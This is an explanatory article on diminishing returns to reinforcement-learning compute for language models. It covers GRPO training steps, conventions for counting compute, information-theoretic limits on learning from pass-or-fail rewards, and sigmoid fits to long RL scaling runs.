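# Diminishing returns to reinforcement-learning compute and the value of very large RL budgets

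## How reinforcement-learning compute is spent, and what diminishing returns can mean

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers once used RL mainly to make chatbots helpful and polite. Since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, they have also used RL to train models to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science at length before answering. RL took a few per cent of the training budget or less in the early reasoning models, but within a year one company claimed to use about as much computation for RL as for pretraining.

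Researchers disagree about how much capability each further unit of RL compute adds, and about whether a company that can afford a very large RL budget gains a lead that poorer developers cannot close. RL compute here means all the computation used for RL after pretraining, both to generate attempts and to update the model on them.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RL, and described the run in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

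Take one competition maths problem with a known numerical answer. The model writes 16 separate solutions, each with its full reasoning. One such complete attempt is a rollout. A program then compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise; a score that a program can assign in this way is a verifiable reward. (DeepSeek added a smaller matter, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.) The next quantity is the advantage of each rollout, which is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

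$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct rollouts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a correct line of algebra in a wrong solution also becomes less likely. The method also limits how far one update can move the model, and DeepSeek's version penalises drift from a reference copy.

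Each step of the R1-Zero run did this for 32 problems, for a total of 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 rollouts are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update except the drift penalty. The model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 contains no success about 85% of the time, but generating the group takes just as much compute. Problems also stop being useful as the model masters them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, filter out groups with identical rewards before the update, but generating those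 groups still uses compute.

Two measures of success recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt; DeepSeek estimated it by averaging over 4 to 64 responses per question, depending on the size of the test. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ widely. A model with a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem on a test has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. RL of the kind above works by making existing successes more frequent, so a large rise in pass@1 does not by itself show that the model can solve problems it could never solve before.

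### Counting the compute

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication. Running a model forward over a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. Learning from that token also requires a backward pass, which takes about 4 more, so pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. In RL the model must first generate the token, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter per token, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it.

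Papers count this compute differently. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for running the reference copy, for a total of 10, while *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only the 6 from the training pass. The compute reported for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of 1.7. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts generated and trained tokens separately, which is more careful when a recipe discards some rollouts, because a discarded token takes 2 and a used one takes 8. The number of updates is not a safe substitute for compute either, because some runs in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mix ordinary text into the RL batches and use more compute for the same number of updates.

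Many studies instead report GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. GPU-hours track monetary cost more closely, but they can differ substantially from operation counts because generation uses the hardware inefficiently. A chip can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel during training, but it has to generate them one after another, and each new token needs a pass through the model whose speed depends on how fast the chip can read memory, as *History Rhymes* (2025) explains. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations by the count above, but *RollPacker* (2025) found that it took about 70% of the time in each step. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measured 64% to 82%, with the share rising as the permitted response length rose.

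Uneven response lengths make this worse. In the workloads *RollPacker* examined, three quarters of responses ended within about 1,100 tokens while the longest ran to 16,000, and chips that had finished their share sat idle until the last one was done. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that in one trace from a 32-billion-parameter model, waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half of all GPU time. Overlapping generation with training helps in some set-ups. Khatri and colleagues, who measure compute in GPU-hours, found that a streaming arrangement reached the same final performance much sooner, which they attribute to reduced idle time. An engineering gain like this may not appear if compute is measured in operations instead. *TAILROLL* (2026), however, found that asynchronous training did not reduce idle time within the generation phase.

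R1-Zero's RL compute is a smaller share of its pretraining compute when measured in operations than in GPU-hours. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Khatri and colleagues give this as 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, measured in GPU-hours. If every rollout had run to the length limit (32,768 tokens, then 65,536 after step 8,200), the run would have generated about 0.21 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at 10 operations per parameter, that comes to roughly $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the pretraining of the base model at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which makes the RL share at most 2.6%. The actual share is lower, since many rollouts must have stopped short of the limit.

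Epoch AI itself cites a much higher figure, about 20% of pretraining compute, for DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero. This figure assumes some 2 trillion generated tokens, around ten times what the published settings allow for R1-Zero. Since R1's own training took only another 41,000 GPU-hours, the 20% figure looks like an overestimate. It is also a reason to be cautious about estimated RL shares for companies that publish no settings.

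### The growth of RL's share

OpenAI is one of those companies. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, which came out about four months later. The evidence is a chart from OpenAI's launch presentation with compute on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI argues that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores about 25% on AIME, which would be implausible if that were all the compute used to train it.

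In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4. The announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), described RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Stephanie Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. A chart in the launch video appeared to show Grok 4's RL compute as equal to its pretraining compute. The comparison is xAI's claim about its own product, and the announcement doesn't give GPU-hours or operations for either stage. If the chart compared GPU-hours, RL probably still used fewer operations than pretraining.

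The share matters because it determines how much the next increase in RL adds to total training compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that when RL compute equals 1% of pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, an increase of less than a tenth. At R1-Zero's 3.75%, the same multiplication adds about a third. At parity, it raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. The early gains from RL therefore required little additional compute, even if RL is an inefficient way to turn compute into capability, but a developer at Grok 4's reported level would need far more total compute for another tenfold increase in RL.

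### Four claims under one phrase

Most charts of RL progress plot the score against compute on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such charts make the results look better than they are. A straight line on them means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last, even though it looks like steady progress.

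The equation for a straight line on these charts is $S = a + b \log_{10} C$, where $S$ is the score and $C$ is compute. Suppose $b$ is 10 points and a budget of $1 million yields a score of 40. Then $10 million yields 50 and $100 million yields 60. Going from 40 to 50 costs an extra $9 million, and going from 50 to 60 costs an extra $90 million. Scores on a test with a maximum cannot follow such a line forever, so the line must bend into an S-curve at some point, although the middle of an S-curve looks quite straight. Forethought points out that the charts for plain repeated sampling, in which a model just tries many times, look much the same between about 20% and 80%. A straight line is therefore not evidence that a method is especially good.

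People who speak of "diminishing returns" to RL may mean any of these:

- The score on a bounded test flattens as RL compute grows.
- Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed gain, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
- A unit of compute buys less capability in RL than it does in pretraining.
- A larger RL budget yields no lasting lead over developers with smaller ones.

Flattening is the easiest form of diminishing returns to show, but it implies the least. Scores near 100% can barely rise, whatever the training method. Flattening is more interesting when the curve levels off well below the maximum, and Khatri and colleagues fit their runs with an S-shaped curve that allows for this.

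The fixed gain per tenfold increase in compute is a different prediction, because it implies no ceiling. It also doesn't show whether the gain is worth the cost. A developer may find it worth paying ten times as much for ten more points if those points turn an unreliable assistant into one that customers will trust with their accounts.

Comparing RL with pretraining requires measuring how fast capability rises with compute for each, on a common scale. Ord argues that RL comes out far behind. But his arithmetic shows that a developer can accept this and still be right to spend the next dollar on RL, if RL is a small part of the budget and a tenfold increase in it is cheap.

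No single training curve can settle the claim about a lasting lead, because the claim compares two developers. It depends on what the extra capability is worth and on how easily a follower (a developer with a much smaller budget than frontier companies) can get it another way, such as distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A small example shows that a test score can flatten while the lead remains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers tasks made of many steps, all of which must go right. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the length of task it completes half the time is $H = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$. Imagine that each tenfold increase in the RL budget cuts the error rate per step by a factor of ten:

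| RL budget | Score on a test of single steps | Gain over the row above | Steps in a task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | about 7 |
| 10 | 99% | 9 points | about 69 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.9 points | about 693 |

Returns have almost vanished on the single-step test. The largest spender leads the middle one by 0.9 points, which most readers of a benchmark table would call a tie. But the largest spender completes tasks ten times as long, and that ratio will not shrink if the middle spender's budget stays at a tenth of the largest and it can't copy the result.

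The numbers in this example are invented, and the assumptions are generous. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself finds that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over a long task, and notes that they may correct their own mistakes. More RL also may not cut errors by a constant factor. The example shows only that a flat benchmark score does not prove that more RL spending is worthless. Conversely, RL could improve a model steeply with every dollar and still give its owner no lasting lead, if a follower could distil the result within a few months for a hundredth of the price.

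## The theoretical case that each unit of RL compute teaches a model little

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that RL improves a model's capabilities less per unit of compute than pretraining does, because it gives the model less information to learn from. He estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. The argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on any training run.

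### Bits per token

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. This feedback can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most an untrained model can learn from each token. Once the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, the next token is predictable enough that the model can learn only about 3 bits from it.

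In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model writes a whole rollout and then receives at most one bit of information. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore treats 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for long reasoning. At that length, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or one thirty-thousandth of the amount per token in pretraining.

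The gap widens for longer tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, when allowed about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that such a task needs about a million tokens of output. Training on tasks like these would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens.

Ord checks his figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens. At roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, that comes to 3 bits per token. But this check measures the space the parameters take up, which is a poor guide to how much the model retains. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites evidence that neural networks store about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave GPT-4 with only 0.2 bits per token. Even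 then, the model would retain 2,000 times as much from a token of pretraining as it could receive from a token in a 10,000-token rollout.

### How the success rate changes the count

A pass-or-fail score carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose $p$ is 0.01. A success would be a great surprise and carry 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred rollouts. The other 99 are failures, which carry about 0.014 bits each because everyone expected them. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout. If someone showed the model the correct answer instead, it could learn 6.6 bits every time.

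| Chance of success | Most bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Tokens per bit, rollouts of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 876,000 | 88 million |

GRPO falls short of these figures when successes are rare. At $p = 0.01$, a group of 16 rollouts could carry up to 1.3 bits, but most groups contain no success and so provide no learning signal.

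Lengthening a task usually lowers the success rate as well. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step task half the time, but it completes a task ten times as long only about once in a thousand attempts. Each rollout of the longer task uses ten times as many tokens and carries about a ninetieth of the information, so the bits per token fall about 900-fold. Developers can avoid most of this loss by choosing tasks that the model already solves about half the time, but then they need a supply of such tasks at every level of difficulty.

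Ord also points out that many practical uses require success rates above 99%, and a model already close to that level learns very little from each further success. The reliability gains customers would value most may therefore come from rollouts that carry very little information.

### Why the length of the rollout doesn't help

A rollout contains thousands of tokens, so it may seem odd to credit it with a single bit. But the model wrote those tokens itself, and they contain no information about which answers the grader accepts. Thinking Machines Lab turns this into a short proof for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one rollout is a product, $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$, where $S$ is the direction that would make the rollout more likely and $\text{Adv}$ is its advantage. Given the training so far, $S$ doesn't depend on the unknown reward function $R$. Whatever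 the update reveals about $R$ must therefore come through the advantage:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is. If the advantage can take $B$ distinct values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of model size or rollout length.

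The proof covers only policy gradients. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model could learn much more from each attempt if the RL method also trained it to predict what it observes. This matters most for tasks with tools, where the transcript includes text the model did not write, such as error messages, file contents and search results. A policy gradient doesn't train the model to predict that text.

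Thinking Machines Lab also tested a prediction of this count using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. If RL provides few bits, even the smallest add-on should have enough capacity for everything the model learns. The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak performance as training all 8 billion. In supervised training on large datasets, however, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learning slowed. These results fit the bound, but they can't show whether a rollout provides one bit or a few.

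By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Its AIME score rose by 62 points during that run, so a small amount of information can evidently improve a model's score a lot.

### From bits to capability

The information bound limits capability only if the model needs many bits to improve. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) makes this link precise in some settings by proving bounds that relate the information an agent gathers in a repeated task to its regret, the reward it loses by not choosing the best action. A simple case is memorising a random number, where every bit has to come from the feedback. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on this task. In line with the theory, a learner that saw the number needed roughly a fixed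 number of episodes, while one told only "right" or "wrong" needed more episodes as the problem grew.

A pretrained language model is different because it may already have most of what it needs. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how little RL may have to add. They froze an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and let RL adjust only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which control fixed changes throughout the network. Whatever the model learned had to fit into 208 bits. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The run used 90,000 rollouts, which could have delivered up to 90,000 bits, so the limit of one bit per rollout did not hold this model back.

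The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict worked solutions token by token. It reached only 83% with 13 trainable numbers and 84% with 120, where RL reached 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training forces the model to store everything in a solution, including its wording, because nothing marks which features matter. In RL, features that help the model succeed correlate with high rewards across many rollouts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

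The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it appears. The same paper's main table gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, and from that baseline, training 13 numbers would add less than 4 points. The harder tests give better evidence. In a separate set of runs, training 13 numbers raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model. But all the tests were in mathematics, and the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable numbers for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that RL mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

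A second objection is that bits from pretraining and bits from RL differ in value. Most of what a model learns from web text has no bearing on any particular task, and Ord himself gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this difference to explain why RL can improve a model within as few as ten steps. In its account, RL supplies much less information than pretraining, but all of it concerns success at the task, while most of what pretraining supplies has little to do with the task and may drown out the part that does.

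The essay supports this with the claim that RL beats training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. This supports the account less than it appears to, because the proof above shows that the model's own tokens carry no information about the reward. Imitating successes therefore also yields at most one bit per rollout, and it makes no use of the failures. The reward bit is also not pure signal, since GRPO penalises the good steps in a failed solution along with the bad ones, and averaging out those errors takes many rollouts. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the signal may be very noisy.

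The essay still accepts the central point about scarcity. RL works when the behaviour a developer wants is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and it can't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add a "mid-training" stage, which uses ordinary token prediction to teach the model similar behaviour until it succeeds often enough for RL to begin. On this view, the information bound matters once developers want skills far from anything in the earlier training. The experiments with tiny updates don't test that case.

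Ord thinks RL succeeds despite its low information efficiency because the inefficiency limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. In contrast, pretraining on the whole web taught early GPT models skills that their developers had not planned. Ord therefore expects RL to produce large gains on the tasks that developers choose and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. Results on benchmarks close to the training tasks can't confirm or refute this hypothesis. If it is right, scores on targeted benchmarks will overstate how much a larger RL budget improves the model in general.

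### Denser feedback

A developer can raise the bound by giving the model more than a pass or a fail. If a programming task has ten tests and the reward is the number passed, the eleven possible scores can carry up to 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Another option is to score each step of the reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary RL to learning chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but gets no help finding the bad move. Suppose a grader marks 50 steps of a 10,000-token solution as right or wrong. If the marks were independent and each was equally likely to be right or wrong, they would carry 50 bits, or 0.005 per token. That is 50 times the pass-or-fail limit but only 1/600 of pretraining's 3 bits per token. In practice,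 an early mistake often ruins everything after it. If the marks show only where the first mistake occurred, there are 51 possibilities, and the marks carry less than 6 bits. The grader must also be accurate, because the model will learn from its errors too.

A learned critic, or value function, is a model that predicts the final score of an unfinished rollout. Comparing its predictions before and after a step gives an estimate of whether that step helped. A critic trained only on the same pass-or-fail scores adds no new information about what the grader rewards. It reduces noise by helping to assign credit to the right tokens, and it may save compute if the developer uses it to stop rollouts that are likely to fail. RL can then need less compute, but the bound on information per rollout stays the same. A critic trained on human grades for each step does add new information, as does distillation,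 in which a stronger model can grade every token with little compute.

In practice, critics have been less useful than this suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that value functions do worse than GRPO-style methods for language models, though it gives no figures.

### Bits and dollars

Capability gained per dollar is the number of rollouts a dollar buys, times the bits per rollout, times the capability gained per bit. Ord's argument limits only the bits per rollout. R1-Zero's run cost about $202,000 for 5.3 million rollouts, or about 4 cents each. At no more than one bit per rollout, that is at least about 4 cents per bit. Whether that is expensive depends on how much capability a bit adds. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports improving reasoning performance by more than 20% for $9, including evaluation, by applying RL with LoRA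 to a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Rollouts can also get cheaper without carrying less information. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the compute efficiency of RL has probably improved substantially since o1 and o3.

For the same reason, the bound can't confirm estimates of how test scores respond to RL compute, such as Ord's claim in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A low yield per rollout also doesn't imply that the yield is falling. If tasks stayed the same length and the model kept succeeding about half the time, the millionth rollout could carry as much information as the first. The yield falls if progress requires longer tasks, or if developers run out of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

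## Controlled training runs that fit a curve with a ceiling

The limit on information per rollout doesn't determine whether the gain from each further rollout shrinks as training goes on. Researchers can measure this by training one model for a long time and plotting its score against the compute used. Khatri and colleagues did this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training, in what they describe as the first large systematic study of its kind. They found that, for a given model, recipe and set of problems, the score approaches a ceiling well below 100%, and more RL compute then adds almost nothing. But a different recipe or a larger model can raise the ceiling, and some of the changes that raise it improve the score only with a large compute budget.

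These runs are evidence for diminishing returns in the sense that scores flatten on a bounded test. They don't compare RL with pretraining or show whether a developer with a very large RL budget keeps a lead.

### The curve

The study describes each run with a sigmoidal law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the model's pass@1 after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, $R_0$ is its starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, $A - R_0$. The efficiency exponent, $B$, sets how steeply the score climbs around that midpoint. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

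Suppose a model starts at 0.30, has a ceiling of 0.60 and an exponent of 2:

| RL compute | Gain since the start | Score | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.06 | 0.36 | – |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 2 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 4 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.282 | 0.582 | 0.042 |
| 8 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.295 | 0.595 | 0.013 |

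The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds 1.3 points. Well past the midpoint, each doubling reduces the remaining gap to the ceiling to about a quarter of its size ($1/2^B$). With an exponent of 1, each doubling would only halve the gap, and the model would still be 3.3 points below its ceiling at 8 times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

$A$ therefore sets the performance at which a run levels off, while $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ determine how quickly it gets there. A recipe that improves quickly can perform better in a short test but worse in a long run than a slower recipe with a higher ceiling.

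### The runs

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 maths problems. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on worked examples of reasoning. In each RL step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems, or 768 in all. To limit the reasoning's length, the researchers interrupted it after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens by inserting a statement that time was up, and the model then had to answer. Each run used 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model.

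The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of them 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

Khatri and colleagues tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best settings in a recipe they named ScaleRL and tested variants of it for 16,000 GPU-hours each. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. It had 7,400 steps with a larger batch of 2,048 rollouts, or about 15 million rollouts in total. At 16 rollouts per problem, that is enough to go through the whole collection of problems 18 times. DeepSeek also used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, although its chips were older and its model was far larger.

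### Why a sigmoid

Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, which here would take the form $R = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the sigmoid is approximately a power law with $D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$. The two curves differ at low compute, where the power law falls without limit, so fitting it requires discarding the early part of the run. RL runs have few points to spare, with only about 75 in the longest run in the study.

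Khatri and colleagues fitted both curves to that run. Fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the estimate dropped to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, which leaves much less of the run to predict.

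The comparison is slightly biased against the power law. The sigmoid fit searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. But the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is far from both limits, so the restriction probably didn't produce the result.

The researchers left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits. During this period, roughly one pass through the problems, the score rises quickly and almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes behave erratically. Including the early data hardly mattered for the longest run, where the estimated ceiling was still 0.645 from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.655 from the entire run. Three independent ScaleRL runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the researchers treat 0.02 as the margin of error on $A$. They give no margin for $B$ because its error depends on the value of $A$.

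Other groups have since used the same curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits it to runs using the number of generated attempts as a proxy for compute. The estimated ceiling fell by only 1.6% when the researchers removed the last 30% of the data, but they still regard such fits as supplementing long runs rather than replacing them. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that unstable runs did not follow the curve. For those runs, it takes the best score before any collapse as the ceiling.

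### How much the predictions tested

The main evidence for the curve is that it predicted scores the researchers had not yet measured. They fitted it to the first half of the 100,000-GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. They did the same with the 16,000-GPU-hour runs, using the first 8,000 GPU-hours for the fit.

In both cases, however, most of the gain came before the prediction began. By the fitted values, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000, so the last 50,000 GPU-hours added at most about 3 points to the pass rate. A standard ScaleRL run had made about 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours. These tests show that once a run has begun to flatten, it keeps flattening predictably. They are weaker evidence that a developer can find the ceiling while the score is still climbing steeply.

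*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports one fit whose midpoint was near the end of the available data and whose ceiling came out at exactly 1, the highest value the procedure allowed. The paper warns that its fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits, and finds that a log-linear law also fits the same data well.

### What raises the ceiling

The fitted values for the larger experiments show which changes affect the ceiling and which affect speed. The last column follows from the other three.

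| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Exponent $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model, 768 rollouts per step | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 | about 9,800 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
| Reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | about 36,000 |
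| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | about 16,000 |

Longer reasoning and larger batches each raise the ceiling by 3.5 points, which is not far outside the margin of error. Both also make the model improve much more slowly. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 93% of its gain, while the run with longer reasoning has made only 44%. A developer who compared the two at that point would choose the standard setting despite its lower ceiling, which would be the right choice for a developer with 8,000 GPU-hours available.

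A developer who reaches the ceiling of a low-compute recipe can therefore still make progress by switching to one that uses more, but here a gain of 3.5 points took four to five times the compute.

The total number of rollouts in a batch seems to matter more than how they are divided among problems. Khatri and colleagues kept the total fixed and varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, and the curves stayed much the same. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise finds that the total number of rollouts per update is what matters.

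The larger model made the biggest difference. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It passed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute, and its ceiling was 6.5 to 10 points higher. That comparison covers only RL compute, and a larger model also takes more compute to pretrain. It also doesn't separate the effect of size from other differences in how the two models were built. Still, the result suggests that much of what RL can achieve depends on the model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also finds that a lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after RL.

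Two technical choices also raised the ceiling in the shorter tests. The more striking one was a fix for rounding errors. Generation and training run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small errors can distort it. The Chinese developer MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large in the model's final layer and used 32-bit numbers there. When Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

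The other choice is the loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update. The model that generated a rollout is usually a few updates older than the current one, so the loss weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older model. GRPO and a popular variant, DAPO, ignore a token once its probability has moved past a set limit in the direction of the update. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the token's weight but still uses the token in the update. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole rollout. In the short tests, CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO.

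DAPO was also very sensitive to the limit itself. Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.530 with a limit of 0.26 and 0.480 with a limit of 0.27. Such a small change seems unlikely to alter what the model can eventually learn. These were short runs of a recipe that tends to become unstable, so the estimates may partly reflect how stable each run was. With CISPO, moving the limit from 4 to 8 made no significant difference.

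The same caution applies to the study's comparison with established recipes. ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling than versions of DAPO and of the recipes that DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax had published, but the DeepSeek version became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The usual warning sign of instability was truncation, which happens when a rollout hits the length limit before the model finishes. Runs typically broke down when 10% to 15% of rollouts were truncated. In ScaleRL runs on the 8B model, the truncated share stayed below 5% for most of training.

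In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Khatri and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot make up for a recipe with a low ceiling. If so, a developer with a large budget and a poor recipe can be outperformed by one with less money and a better recipe. A good recipe is also easier to copy than a cluster of chips, at least once someone publishes it.

### What mainly changes the speed

Most of the other choices affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The clearest example is PipelineRL, the streaming arrangement, which reduces idle time without changing the ceiling much. However, according to an appendix to the paper, PipelineRL also raises the ceiling. The longer tests support the first claim, because removing PipelineRL from ScaleRL changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

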